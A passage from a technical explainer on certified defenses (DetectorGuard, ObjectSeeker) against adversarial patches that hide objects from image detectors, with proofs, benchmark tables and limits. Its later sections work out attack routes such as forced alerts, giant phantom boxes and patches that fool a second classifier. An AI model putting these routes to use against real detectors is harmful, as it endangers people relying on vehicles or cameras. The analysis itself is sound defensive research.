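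A small object has no such surplus of features. The pedestrian from the street photograph, 40 by 100 pixels in a 640-pixel-wide image, shrinks to 26 by 65 when the image is scaled to 416 pixels. Counted the same way, the pedestrian affects a block of about 8 by 12 features. A patch on the torso wipes out 8 of the block's 12 rows across its full width. Each surviving feature covers an area that includes only the top of the head or the feet at its edge, so the certificate will almost certainly fail.

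Making the patch smaller helps only a little. An 8-by-8-pixel patch has a sixteenth of the area of a 32-by-32-pixel patch, but the formula gives 40 / 8 = 5, so it still corrupts a block of 5 by 5 features. Even a single pixel can corrupt 5 features per side, because the receptive field is much larger than the pixel. In a test with a simulated perfect base detector, shrinking the patch from 32 to 8 pixels per side raised certified recall by only 2.0 percentage points for close patches and 2.8 for over-patches.

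### Certified recall

Xiang and Mittal first set each base detector's confidence threshold so that it found 80% of the objects in clean images, or 60% for the harder MS COCO. With YOLOv4 and a 32-by-32-pixel patch, about 0.6% of the image, they obtained these results:

| Dataset | Far-patch | Close-patch | Over-patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 24.6% | 18.6% | 7.5% |
| MS COCO | 10.1% | 6.5% | 1.9% |
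| KITTI | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% |

These were the first certified results for hiding attacks on object detectors, but the certified rates are low. For about 98 of every 100 objects in the KITTI driving dataset, the certificate does not rule out that an attacker who can place a patch on the object could hide it without an alert.

The far-patch column is the most revealing because it measures how often the predictor forms a cluster on an object in a clean image. DetectorGuard counts a patch as far when it is at least 8 grid steps from the object. A window is only 8 features wide, so no window can contain both a corrupted feature and a point inside the object's box, and the patch cannot change the map inside the box. Even with a perfect base detector, simulated from the annotations, far-patch certified recall on PASCAL VOC was only 28.6%, which means the predictor misses about seven in ten objects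 before any attack.

A small experiment with several patches supports this reading. On 50 PASCAL VOC images, far-patch certified recall was 27.3% for one 32-pixel patch and stayed at exactly 27.3% for two patches of 32, 24 or 16 pixels. Over-patch recall fell from 8.7% with one 32-pixel patch to 3.1% with two. (The test covered only a sixteenth of the possible position pairs, so the two-patch figures are upper estimates and not full certificates.)

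A better base detector would not change much. Replacing YOLOv4 with the perfect detector raised over-patch recall by less than one percentage point on every dataset. The weak part is BagNet. In the PatchGuard experiments, a classifier built on a BagNet with 17-by-17-pixel receptive fields had 55.1% accuracy on clean ImageNet images and 32.3% certified accuracy against a patch covering 1% of the image. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) puts undefended classifiers above 80%. The survey calls the conflict between small receptive fields and clean performance fundamental and "seemingly unresolvable", since smaller receptive fields cover less of the object as well as less of the patch. It rates DetectorGuard's robustness as low. ObjectSeeker later avoided the problem by dropping the robust classifier, and certified considerably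 more objects.

Recall also depends on how the predictor combines its local scores. Besides clipping, Xiang and Mittal tried PatchGuard's own method, which deletes the highest-scoring window for each class in case a patch produced it. This helps against false evidence, but the deleted window may contain the real object. In the worst case, the attacker destroys one block of true evidence and the defense deletes another. With a perfect base detector, over-patch recall on PASCAL VOC was 4.7% with this method and 8.3% with clipping. On KITTI, far-patch recall was 17.4% with this method and 31.6% with clipping.

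### Object size and the evaluation subset

Small objects account for much of the gap between datasets. In PASCAL VOC, 15.2% of the objects are smaller than the patch, compared with 44.5% in MS COCO and 44.6% in KITTI. Three quarters of KITTI's objects are smaller than a 64-by-64-pixel square, which helps explain why its certified recall falls from 30.6% to 10.9% when the patch is close to the object.

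Certified recall also varies widely between classes. Dogs, which tend to fill much of the picture in PASCAL VOC, have a certified recall of about 60% against close patches, over three times the average for all classes. Xiang and Mittal argue that it is better for recall to be higher on large objects, because missing a large nearby object is more dangerous than missing a small distant one. That is mostly true for a car about to brake. But nearly everything looks small in images from a surveillance camera on a tall building or a drone at 60 metres, so the overall figures, or worse ones, are the relevant guide there.

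All the main certified figures come from subsets of 500 images, because checking every patch position is slow, while the full PASCAL VOC test set and MS COCO validation set have about 5,000 images each. Using subsets doesn't affect the individual proofs, but it means the percentages are estimates for the full benchmark. If a subset contained 1,200 objects, for example, a result of 24.6% would have a margin of error of roughly 2.4 percentage points, and somewhat more because objects in the same image resemble each other. The overall conclusions still hold, but differences of a point or so between base detectors are hard to interpret.

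### False alerts and other costs

On clean images, DetectorGuard's output is the base detector's output unless it raises a false alert. False alerts are therefore its only cost in accuracy, and the cost is small:

| Dataset | Average precision, YOLOv4 alone | With DetectorGuard | False alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 92.9% | 92.4% | 4.0% |
| MS COCO | 73.6% | 73.4% | 1.6% |
| KITTI | 93.1% | 92.4% | 1.7% |

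With Faster R-CNN, the false alert rates were 2.9%, 0.9% and 1.4%. When Xiang and colleagues later ran the published code with two newer detectors on PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, they measured rates between 1.4% and 5.2%.

Some of these alerts count as false because there was no attack, even though the base detector did miss a real object. On PASCAL VOC, the false alert rate was 4.0% with YOLOv4 and 0.9% with the perfect base detector. The objectness map was the same in both cases, so most of YOLOv4's false alerts must come from places where the predictor marked a real object and YOLOv4 had no adequate box for it. An operator might want to know about these misses, but the alert is a poor way to find out because DetectorGuard withholds all the boxes in the image and doesn't identify the missed object.

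The false alert rate also depends on the base detector's confidence threshold. A higher threshold leaves fewer boxes to explain the map, so more clusters remain unexplained. Average precision covers the whole range of thresholds, which is probably why it falls by only half a point on PASCAL VOC even though 4.0% of the images trigger an alert at the chosen setting.

Every setting that would certify more objects also produces more false alerts. Lowering T keeps more 1s on the map, and relaxing the cluster rule lets smaller groups count. With a smaller window, a patch can reach fewer windows, but the model must classify each one from less of the image. Xiang and Mittal chose their default T for PASCAL VOC to keep false alerts below 1% with the perfect detector, so an operator who could tolerate more alerts could certify more objects with the same model.

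DetectorGuard adds a modest amount of computation because BagNet processes each image only once and all the windows reuse its features. On PASCAL VOC, YOLOv4 took 54.0 milliseconds per image, the objectness predictor 48.5 and the explainer 0.2. The models can run in parallel on two graphics processors in 54.2 milliseconds, but running them on one takes about twice as long as running YOLOv4 alone.

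These rates apply when there is no attack. The theorem doesn't limit alerts during an attack, and the attacker may want to cause them. Xiang and colleagues note in their survey that a defense that only detects attacks cannot stop an attacker from making it alert constantly. Clipping keeps local scores from falling below zero but sets no upper limit, so a patch that gets high object scores from BagNet but isn't detected by YOLOv4 would produce an unexplained cluster in every frame. An unattended camera would then record only alerts while the poster stayed up, and the pedestrian would be hidden along with every other object, though not silently.

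## How does ObjectSeeker prove that an object stays detected?

DetectorGuard certifies few objects because it depends on a weak classifier. ObjectSeeker, which Xiang and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023, needs only an ordinary detector. It runs the detector many times on the image, each time with a different part blanked out. Some of these masked views cover the whole patch, so the detector finds the same objects in them as it would in the same views without an attack. The rest of the proof shows that the attacker can't make ObjectSeeker lose those detections afterwards.

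### Blanking out half the image

The defense has no information about the patch's location or size. PatchCleanser, an earlier masking defense for image classifiers, moves a mask slightly larger than the patch across the image, so its operator has to assume a patch size in advance. ObjectSeeker instead draws k evenly spaced vertical lines and k horizontal ones. Each line divides the image into two parts, and the software blanks out each part in turn. This gives 4k masked views, or 120 with the default k = 30. The detector also runs once on the unmasked image.

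On the 640-by-480-pixel street photograph, the vertical lines are about 21 pixels apart and the horizontal ones about 16. If a poster stands 30 pixels to the right of a pedestrian, at least one vertical line runs between them. Blanking out everything to the right of that line removes the poster and leaves the pedestrian whole. If the poster instead covers the pedestrian's legs, blanking out everything below a horizontal line just above the poster leaves the head and torso, which are often enough for a detector to find the pedestrian.

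The proof works for a poster of any size or shape, as long as some line separates it from enough of the pedestrian. Different views can recover different objects, such as the pedestrian in one and the car in another.

### From 121 detector runs to one list of boxes

Xiang and colleagues call the boxes from the unmasked image base boxes and those from the masked views masked boxes. Returning all of them would find most of the objects, but it would also report the same pedestrian dozens of times, and precision would collapse. ObjectSeeker therefore prunes the list:

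1. It keeps every base box.
2. It drops a masked box if a single base box with the same label covers more than a share τ of it. The default τ is 0.6.
3. It groups the remaining masked boxes of each class with DBSCAN, joining two boxes if one covers more than 90% of the other.
4. It replaces each group with one box that covers all its members, and adds these merged boxes to the base boxes.

On a clean image, the detector usually finds the object in the unmasked view, so step 2 removes the masked boxes. In one of the paper's examples, a motorbike has one base box and eight masked boxes, and ObjectSeeker returns only the base box. When a hiding attack removes the base box, nothing covers the masked boxes, so ObjectSeeker merges and reports them.

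A detector returns a list of boxes rather than the single label a classifier must choose, so ObjectSeeker can add boxes from different masked views without a vote when the views differ. It also keeps every base box, so any phantom among them stays in the output.

A stray box in just one of the 120 views can become a false positive, so ObjectSeeker demands more confidence from masked boxes than from base boxes. With γ as the confidence threshold for base boxes, the threshold for masked boxes is

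max(α, γ + (1 − γ) × β),

where α and β are constants that Xiang and colleagues set for each detector and dataset. For the YOLOR detector on PASCAL VOC both are 0.8, so a base threshold of 0.5 gives a masked threshold of 0.9. Lowering the masked threshold would certify more objects but also let more wrong boxes through.

### The certificate

As in DetectorGuard, the certification procedure checks one object, with true box b, against every allowed patch position. For each position, it runs the detector on the masked views in which the whole patch is blanked out. It looks for a masked box bₘ with the right label that satisfies

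(τ × |bₘ| − |bₘ outside b|) / |b| > T,

where the bars count pixels and T is the share of the object that the output must cover. If it finds such a box for every position, ObjectSeeker is certified for the object.

Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 60 pixels wide and 100 tall, so |b| is 6,000. A poster covers the legs. In the view with the lower part of the image blanked out, the detector draws a 60-by-60-pixel box around the upper body, 5 pixels too far to the left. This box has 3,600 pixels, of which 300 lie outside the true box. With τ = 0.6, the formula gives

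(0.6 × 3,600 − 300) / 6,000 = 1,860 / 6,000 = 0.31.

Whatever the poster shows, ObjectSeeker will return a "person" box that covers more than 31% of this pedestrian. The argument has three steps.

First, the attacker can't prevent the detector from finding the upper-body box. The patch lies entirely in the blanked-out part of this view, so the detector receives the same pixels and gives the same output with or without an attack. The attacker controls all the base boxes and the masked boxes from every view that still shows some of the patch. The proof holds whatever those boxes are.

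Second, pruning removes the upper-body box only when a base box that overlaps it remains. If no base box covers more than 60% of the upper-body box, the upper-body box survives step 2, and it covers 3,300 of the pedestrian's 6,000 pixels, or 55%. If a base box does cover more than 60% of it, ObjectSeeker drops the upper-body box but keeps that base box. The two boxes share more than 2,160 pixels, and at most 300 of these lie outside the true box, so the base box covers more than 1,860 of the pedestrian's pixels, or 31%.

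Third, merging boxes never reduces how much of the pedestrian is covered. An attacker might add false boxes to the group that contains the upper-body box, but the merged box still covers every box in the group.

The guarantee covers labels because ObjectSeeker treats two boxes with different labels as having no overlap, so a "car" box planted over the pedestrian can't displace a "person" box. In DetectorGuard, by contrast, a parked car's box could account for the pedestrian standing in front of it.

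### How little T = 0 demands

The main results use T = 0, which reduces the condition to

|bₘ outside b| < τ × |bₘ|.

A masked box, however small, passes if less than 60% of its area lies outside the true box. A 10-by-10-pixel "person" box on the pedestrian's hat would pass. For that box, the formula gives 60 / 6,000, so the proof guarantees only that some "person" box will cover more than 1% of the pedestrian. That box may also be far too large.

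Xiang and colleagues suggest that T = 0 could be good enough for counting objects or recognising traffic signs, while a robot moving among large obstacles may need a higher value. Traffic signs are a fair example because the certificate includes the label, but counting is more doubtful. If two pedestrians stand side by side, a single "person" box that touches both satisfies the guarantee for each, even though the count is wrong.

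The default setting also limits how much coverage ObjectSeeker can prove. Even if the masked box matches the true box exactly, the formula gives 0.6, so ObjectSeeker cannot certify any object for a T of 0.6 or more. A larger τ would raise this limit, but more duplicates would remain after step 2 and precision would fall.

How much this matters depends on where the patch is. Xiang and colleagues averaged certified recall over the whole range of T for YOLOR on PASCAL VOC and got 34.5% for far patches, 25.7% for close patches and 4.35% for over-patches. The far-patch average is close to its maximum of about 35%, which it would reach if the 58.9% of objects certified at T = 0 all stayed certified up to the limit of 0.6. The T = 0 result therefore understates what the method proves for far patches. For over-patches, the same calculation gives a maximum of almost 11%, and the actual average is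 less than half of that, so many of those certificates guarantee only a small piece of the object.

### Comparison with DetectorGuard

Xiang and colleagues tested both defenses with the same base detectors and a square patch with 1% of the image's pixels. They kept the clean-image recall settings from the DetectorGuard tests. DetectorGuard doesn't certify labels, so they also ran a version of ObjectSeeker that ignores labels when it prunes. With YOLOR, certified recall was:

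| Dataset | Defense | Labels certified? | Far-patch | Close-patch | Over-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | ObjectSeeker | Yes | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| PASCAL VOC | ObjectSeeker | No | 61.9% | 49.8% | 21.5% |
| PASCAL VOC | DetectorGuard | No | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| MS COCO | ObjectSeeker | Yes | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| MS COCO | ObjectSeeker | No | 44.6% | 31.8% | 18.1% |
| MS COCO | DetectorGuard | No | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
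| KITTI | ObjectSeeker | Yes | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |
| KITTI | ObjectSeeker | No | 82.6% | 49.0% | 10.3% |
| KITTI | DetectorGuard | No | 24.2% | 8.3% | 0.7% |

ObjectSeeker certifies more objects in every column, even when it also has to prove the label. Proving the label lowers the share of objects it certifies by about three percentage points on PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, because a detector that sees only part of an object sometimes confuses similar classes, such as motorbikes and bicycles. The drop is almost zero on KITTI, where the researchers merged all the labels into car, pedestrian and cyclist.

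DetectorGuard's figures differ from those in its paper because the two evaluations used different base detectors and patch sizes and defined "far" and "close" differently. The gap between the defenses is much too large for these differences to explain.

ObjectSeeker's 30 lines in each direction are spaced about 3% of the image apart, while a far patch is more than 10% away from the object. A line therefore always fits between the object and the patch, which gives a view that contains the whole object and none of the patch. When certification still fails, the usual reason must be that the detector isn't confident enough about the object once much of the scene around it is blank. A detector that copes better with missing surroundings should certify more objects, with no change to the proof.

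A second detector, Mask R-CNN with a Swin Transformer backbone, did better than YOLOR on PASCAL VOC (68.0% against far patches) but worse on MS COCO (34.9%). The constants for the masked threshold may explain some of this, since they were looser for Swin than for YOLOR on PASCAL VOC and stricter on MS COCO. But the two detectors distribute their confidence scores differently, so the constants aren't directly comparable.

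ObjectSeeker is still weakest against over-patches, which are patches placed on the object itself. A 55-pixel-wide patch, covering 1% of the street photograph, in the middle of the 60-by-100 pedestrian leaves about 22 rows of pixels above it and 22 below. The nearest usable line may be up to 15 pixels beyond the patch's edge, so the detector has to recognise a person from a strip of head or feet between 7 and 22 pixels high. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that ObjectSeeker's certified recall for over-patches is still limited. On KITTI, about nine in ten objects have no certificate against them.

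ObjectSeeker slightly reduces ordinary detection performance. When it certified labels, YOLOR's average precision fell from 94.3% to 92.9% on PASCAL VOC, from 70.3% to 69.3% on MS COCO and from 93.2% to 92.9% on KITTI. DetectorGuard reduced average precision by about the same amount, but it also raised false alerts, which ObjectSeeker never does.

### Larger patches, other shapes and a second patch

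Enlarging the patch from 1% to 10% of the image hardly changed certified recall for far and close patches, because a mask that removes everything on one side of a line removes a large patch there as easily as a small one. Over-patch recall fell gradually, since a larger patch hides more of the object. Tolerance for larger patches is useful on the road, where a poster takes up more of the image as the car approaches. Xiang and colleagues list that growth among the unsolved problems in their 2023 survey, since most certified defenses assume a small patch.

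The patch's shape also made little difference. For rectangular patches covering 1% of the pixels, with aspect ratios from 16:1 to 1:16, far-patch recall stayed between 58.8% and 58.9%, and over-patch recall ranged from 16.8% to 21.3%. A certificate for a rectangle also covers every shape that fits inside it, such as a circle.

The operator doesn't need to know any of these sizes, because ObjectSeeker processes every image the same way. Only the certification procedure needs a stated patch size.

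One mask can still remove two patches on the same side of the pedestrian, but if one is on the left and the other on the right, every mask that removes both also removes the pedestrian. Xiang and colleagues therefore combined masks in pairs, so that a view can keep only a vertical strip or a corner of the image. They started from 40 masks (k = 10) and tested two patches, each covering 0.5% of the pixels. Certified recall on PASCAL VOC was 51.7% for far patches, 24.6% for close ones and 5.1% for over-patches.

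A single patch with the same total area gave figures of 58.9%, 46.7% and 18.0%, so splitting one patch into two helps an attacker who can get near the object. The two-patch figures are probably too high, because the researchers used only 200 images and checked one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions.

The number of views also grows quickly. Forty masks make 1,600 ordered pairs. Many pairs give the same view, which leaves about 530 different views. With the default 30 lines, there would be about 4,600.

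### Computing cost

DetectorGuard takes about twice as long as its base detector. ObjectSeeker runs the base detector 121 times at the default setting, although the runs are independent and can be split across processors. Xiang and colleagues found that DetectorGuard certifies more objects when the available computation is below about 20 times what the base detector uses, and that ObjectSeeker certifies considerably more above that.

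ObjectSeeker took 771 milliseconds per image on one graphics processor and 117 on eight, using 10 lines in each direction and images 1,280 pixels in size. Shrinking the images to 640 pixels cut this to 40 milliseconds, or 25 frames a second, while certified recall, apparently against far patches, fell from 58.8% to 58.4%. At 320 pixels, recall dropped to 41.2%.

Thirty lines had given 58.9%, so the extra twenty added almost nothing when the patch was far from the object. This is because ten lines are spaced about 9% of the image apart, which is already less than the 10% gap that defines a far patch. The extra lines matter when the patch is close to the object or on it, because they let the mask follow the patch's edge more closely.

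Eight graphics processors for one camera is a lot for a car, but much less of a problem for recorded video, which Xiang and colleagues suggest as a use. For real-time systems, they propose running ObjectSeeker on only some frames. This would suit a car that stores the signs it has detected, since one detection during the approach may be enough. The skipped frames have no guarantee, however, so it wouldn't suit a system that processes each frame separately.

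### A variant that limits the size of the box

Xiang and colleagues also built a version that certifies IoU instead of IoA, so a huge box around the whole scene no longer counts as detecting the pedestrian. The main version can't certify IoU because many masked boxes cover only part of an object and have a low IoU with the true box.

The variant separates masked boxes by their distance from the mask. A box more than 5% of the image's width or height away probably shows a whole object, and should look almost the same in every view where the mask is that far away. ObjectSeeker drops such a box only if its IoU with a base box is above 0.8, then applies non-maximum suppression to the remaining distant boxes. It handles boxes near the mask as before.

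The proof again asks how bad the replacement could be. Let A be the part of the true box that the masked box misses, B the part they share, and C the part of the masked box outside the true box, all in pixels. Any box that replaces the masked box has an IoU with the true box of more than

(τ × B − (1 − τ) × C) / (A + B + C).

Suppose the detector sees the whole 60-by-100 pedestrian in a masked view and draws a box of the correct size but 3 pixels too far to the right. Then B is 5,700 pixels, and A and C are 300 each. With τ = 0.8, the formula gives 4,500 / 6,300, or about 0.71, which is above the certification threshold of 0.5.

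With YOLOR, the variant certified 48.3% of the objects in PASCAL VOC and 37.8% of those in MS COCO against far patches. The main version certified 58.9% and 41.5% under its weaker standard, so requiring a well-fitting box lowers the certified share by about 11 points on VOC and 4 on COCO. Average precision was almost unchanged, at 92.8% and 69.2%.

The certificate covers only far patches. If a poster hides the pedestrian's legs, any view without the poster also lacks the legs, and a box around the visible part may have an IoU below 0.5 with the box around the whole pedestrian. Xiang and colleagues say that certifying IoU against close patches and over-patches would need better pruning methods.

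### Later defenses

As of December 2026, no later certified defense seems to protect more objects from hiding patches than ObjectSeeker. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defenses in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, and only DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker were certified. The Princeton group's *patch defense leaderboard* ranks only image classifiers and refers readers to the ObjectSeeker paper for object detection.

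Zheng and colleagues also measured how the certified defenses perform against an actual attack. They used T-SEA, a published method for hiding people, and recorded average precision for the "person" class. With the YOLOv3 detector and one patch, they obtained these results:

| Defense | Type | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.2% |
| DetectorGuard | Certified | 68.5% |
| ObjectSeeker | Certified | 69.2% |
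| PAD | Empirical | 86.6% |
| NAPGuard | Empirical | 87.4% |
| NutNet | Empirical | 87.4% |

ObjectSeeker barely beats DetectorGuard here and is far behind the best empirical defenses, which try to find the patch and remove it. The scoring probably explains part of the gap, because average precision in this test requires an IoU of at least 0.5, and ObjectSeeker often produces only a partial box when a patch covers part of a person. With two patches, its score was almost unchanged at 68.9%, although its standard masks give no guarantee in that case.

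The empirical defenses may score worse against other attacks, because T-SEA wasn't designed to defeat them. When Zheng and colleagues adapted attacks to each empirical defense, many became much weaker, although PAD remained robust. On this evidence, an operator who expects ordinary published patches would do better with NutNet. The reason to choose ObjectSeeker is that attackers may know the defense, but that reason is weak if they can put the patch on the object.

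Most newer certified work, including MRCert by Zhou and colleagues, concerns image classifiers. *CertMask* (2025) improves the choice of masks, and *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) trains a classifier to recognise signs that PatchCleanser's masks partly cover. Surveys also cover detection less often. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists ten earlier surveys of defenses, only one of which covers object detection.

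In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, the closest recent work on detectors, Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) check whether YOLO keeps detecting an object when small changes, such as sensor noise, affect the whole image rather than a patch of it. An exact proof would have to track the possible values at every layer of the network, and they estimate that even a basic version could need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory for a 640-by-640-pixel image. ObjectSeeker avoids this problem because its proof does not depend on the detector's internal computations.

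Liu and colleagues instead test random changes and derive a statistical guarantee, for example that with 99% confidence the object stays detected under at least 99% of such changes. This guarantee is reasonable for random noise, but a patch attacker searches for the rare changes that make the detector miss the object. The remaining 1% could contain every successful attack, so Liu and colleagues' results can't be compared with ObjectSeeker's certified recall.

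## Does a guarantee against hiding also stop phantom objects?

A guarantee against hiding does not stop phantom objects. ObjectSeeker's certificate guarantees a box on the real object, and DetectorGuard's guarantees a box or an alert, but neither rules out extra boxes. If ObjectSeeker is certified for a pedestrian, some "person" box will always touch that pedestrian, however many phantom cars a patch adds to the output.

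Xiang and Mittal use this asymmetry. In an appendix, they point out that a detector that reported every possible box would never miss an object, although most of its boxes would be wrong. Keeping both kinds of error low is hard, but a detector can easily reduce one by allowing more of the other. Because DetectorGuard lets its objectness predictor miss real objects, the guarantee lowers ordinary accuracy only slightly, but the predictor is useless for checking whether a reported box is real.

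### How a phantom passes through each defense

DetectorGuard returns either the base detector's complete list of boxes or an alert with no boxes, so it never removes an individual box. Suppose a patch makes YOLOv4 report a car on an empty stretch of road. If the predictor marks nothing there, DetectorGuard treats the disagreement as a benign mismatch and returns the car. If the patch also fools the predictor, the marks match the box, and DetectorGuard still returns the car. Xiang and Mittal acknowledge in a footnote that attacks that add boxes can also cause a "benign" mismatch.

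Reversing DetectorGuard's rule so that it deletes unsupported boxes wouldn't work. The predictor misses most real objects even without an attack, so DetectorGuard would delete many of their boxes too. Extra boxes don't trigger alerts either. A box can only erase marks from the objectness map, so every phantom makes an alert slightly less likely.

In ObjectSeeker, a phantom object detected in the unmasked image goes directly into the output, and the masked views give the attacker more chances to create one. Each line divides the image into two parts, and each part is blanked in turn to make two masked views. At least one of the two shows some of the patch, so at least 60 of the 120 masked views do. For a 55-pixel-wide patch in the street photograph, the number is between 65 and 67.

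A patch that fails to create a phantom in the full image might succeed in one of these views, where half of the surrounding context is missing. ObjectSeeker could then report a phantom that the undefended detector would not. The higher confidence threshold for masked boxes makes this less likely, but it was chosen for clean images and doesn't guarantee protection against attacks.

The attacker could also use a phantom to spoil a detection without breaking its certificate. Suppose a patch hides all three pedestrians in the unmasked image and adds one "person" box around the whole street. This box covers every "person" box from the masked views, so ObjectSeeker drops them all as duplicates and returns only the giant box. Every certificate still holds because the giant box covers each pedestrian completely and has the right label, but the operator no longer knows where anyone is. The proof allows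 this because it assumes nothing about the boxes from the unmasked image, but it doesn't show whether a patch can make a particular detector draw such a box.

### A correct label beside a wrong one

ObjectSeeker's certificate guarantees that a box with the correct label will be in the output, but it doesn't rule out another box with the wrong label. If a patch makes the detector call a parked car a "bus", ObjectSeeker keeps the "bus" box. Views without the patch still yield a "car" box, and boxes with different labels can't remove each other, so the output contains a car and a bus in the same place.

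The street scene from the beginning shows the effect on the error counts. The table covers the case where ObjectSeeker is certified for the attacked object and the recovered box fits well enough to count as correct.

| Attack | Precision, undefended | Recall, undefended | Precision, ObjectSeeker | Recall, ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 75% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Phantom object | 67% | 80% | 67% | 80% |
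| Relabelling | 60% | 60% | 67% | 80% |

ObjectSeeker completely reverses the hiding attack but does not affect the phantom-object attack. In the relabelling attack, it recovers the real car but does not remove the false bus, so the result is effectively a phantom-object attack.

The operator can't tell from the output which of the two boxes is the guaranteed one. Two labels on one vehicle don't reliably indicate an attack either, because a detector can also confuse a partly masked car with a bus in a clean image.

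### Twenty boxes around the whole picture

The clearest evidence that these guarantees don't limit phantoms is the conversion by Xiang and colleagues, which replaces every alert with one image-sized box per class and leaves certified recall unchanged. On the street photograph, a detector trained on PASCAL VOC would return 20 boxes. Three of them, labelled "person", "car" and "bicycle", would match objects in the photograph. The other 17 would be phantoms, such as an aeroplane, a cow and a sofa. With the 80 classes of MS COCO, 77 of the boxes would be phantoms.

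Xiang and colleagues explain that this construction would not make a good defense. The operator doesn't know in advance which images a patch has altered, so the defense would have to return giant boxes on every image, and it would perform terribly on clean ones. This fairly answers the objection that IoA guarantees are trivial, but good results on clean images don't limit the number of phantom objects in an attacked one.

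Certifying IoU instead of IoA prevents the giant boxes but not phantom objects. A defense could return one well-fitting box for every real object, along with any number of false ones, and still meet the stricter standard. Xiang and colleagues compare their long-term goal to list decoding, a problem in coding theory in which the decoder may return several candidate messages as long as the right one is among them. For object detection, this means returning a list of boxes in which some subset fits all the real objects and the rest can be anything. They leave defending against a stronger attacker, who also wants to add false boxes, to future work.

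### Forcing alerts

Another weakness is that an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can suppress all of DetectorGuard's detections with an ordinary hiding attack on any certified object. When a patch hides a certified dog, for example, DetectorGuard raises an alert and withholds every box in the image. This outcome counts as a success under the certificate, and the guarantee ensures that it happens whenever the base detector draws no box over the object.

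The attacker may not even need a real object to hide, because DetectorGuard sets no upper limit on local scores. Xiang and Mittal don't analyse patches designed to cause alerts, but the published settings allow a rough calculation for a patch that can change an 8-by-8 block of scores.

Suppose a large real object's local scores are all equal and only just high enough to mark the map. If the patch could raise all 64 of its scores equally, they would need to reach a little over twice that level to form a cluster by themselves, even with zeros around them. The scores at the edge of the block are hard to control because the patch covers only a thin strip of their receptive fields. If the patch could raise only the 16 scores in the middle, they would need to reach about seven times that level.

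Either figure is reachable in principle. But the patch must also keep the base detector from drawing a box there, and only an experiment could show how easily one patch can do both.

Capping the scores would weaken such a patch without invalidating the proof, which only requires the scores to be nonnegative. The cap would also discard some evidence from clearly visible objects, so DetectorGuard would probably certify fewer of them.

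### Checking each box with a second classifier

Xiang and Mittal propose a remedy for phantom boxes. They regard a phantom as a piece of the image with the wrong label, which a better classifier could correct. Their procedure crops each reported box and passes the crop to a second classifier, preferably one hardened against patches. If the second classifier labels the crop "background", the procedure deletes the box; otherwise it keeps the box and gives it the new label. Xiang and colleagues suggest that ObjectSeeker could use a similar check to remove boxes with inconsistent labels.

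How well this works depends on how much of the box the patch fills. If the phantom lies away from the patch, or is so large that the patch takes up only a corner of it, the box contains mostly clean road and the second classifier will probably label it "background". If the patch fills most of the box, it may fool the second classifier too. The procedure then returns a box around the patch with a false label. Xiang and Mittal consider this acceptable because the detector has correctly located the patch and a patch has no defined class. They therefore call the procedure a "strong empirical defense", but they report no test of it.

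Experiments so far have usually produced the outcome they accept. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the detector reported the poster itself as the stop sign, and the phantoms that Hartnett and colleagues obtained also appeared within the patch's area. The procedure is therefore best suited to phantoms away from the patch, for which there is much less evidence.

How much a wrong label matters depends on how the label is used. A warehouse robot that steers around every obstacle is little affected if it mistakes a poster for a person. But a car that brakes for stop signs and a camera system that calls a guard when it detects a person both act on the label. An attack on either system succeeds if the detector labels a poster "stop sign" or "person", even if it locates the poster correctly.

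The argument also conflicts with another part of the same paper, where Xiang and Mittal define a false positive as any box that doesn't match a real object in both class and position. An annotator wouldn't draw a "stop sign" box around the poster, so a detector that draws one has made an error. A patch lacks a class only because the usual datasets don't include one. Ji and colleagues' method, Adversarial YOLO, trains a detector to recognise patches by adding them to its training images, and in a system with a "patch" class, labelling a patch as a person is clearly an error.

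A provably robust second classifier wouldn't guarantee protection against phantom objects, because the certified classifiers described so far tolerate only patches that cover a few percent of their image. Suppose a 55-by-55-pixel patch produces a phantom box of 60 by 60 pixels. The patch covers 1% of the full street photograph but 84% of the crop that the second classifier sees, leaving only 16% of its pixels clean.

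### When the check breaks the first guarantee

The second classifier can also make real objects disappear, because in the published procedure it runs last, after DetectorGuard has compared the boxes with the objectness map. Suppose the base detector finds a pedestrian who is carrying a patch. The box matches the pedestrian's cluster in the map, so DetectorGuard raises no alert. If the patch then makes the second classifier label the box "background", the procedure deletes the box and the pedestrian disappears without an alert, which the certificate was meant to rule out. Xiang and Mittal don't discuss this problem, but it follows from the order of the steps.

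Running the second classifier first would avoid this problem. DetectorGuard would then compare the shortened list with the map, find the pedestrian's cluster unexplained and raise an alert. The proof would still hold because it allows the base detector to return any list of boxes, including one shortened by a classifier. However, DetectorGuard would raise additional false alerts whenever the second classifier wrongly deleted a real object's box on a clean image.

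ObjectSeeker has no equally simple solution. The second classifier could check the boxes from the unmasked image before the pruning step without invalidating the certificate. But if it deletes a phantom there, pruning no longer discards the phantom's duplicates found in masked views that still show the patch. If one of these duplicates has a high enough confidence score, the phantom comes back. Checking the masked boxes as well might delete the box that protects a real pedestrian, unless the certification procedure also proves that the second classifier would keep it.

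### What defenses without a proof achieve

A defense that finds the patch and removes it from the image stops both kinds of attack, because the patch can then neither hide a pedestrian nor be detected as one. But most researchers have concentrated on hiding, and Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You*, found that most existing defenses worked only against hiding attacks. They include ObjectSeeker among these.

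Their own defense, NutNet, looks for parts of the image that don't resemble ordinary photographs. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. NutNet processes an image in four steps:

1. It divides a 416-by-416-pixel image into 1,024 blocks of 13 by 13 pixels.
2. The autoencoder rebuilds each block. It has learned to do this well for clean images and badly for anything else.
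3. NutNet marks every block with a large average error and, inside the marked blocks, masks the individual pixels that changed most.
4. The detector receives the image without the masked pixels.

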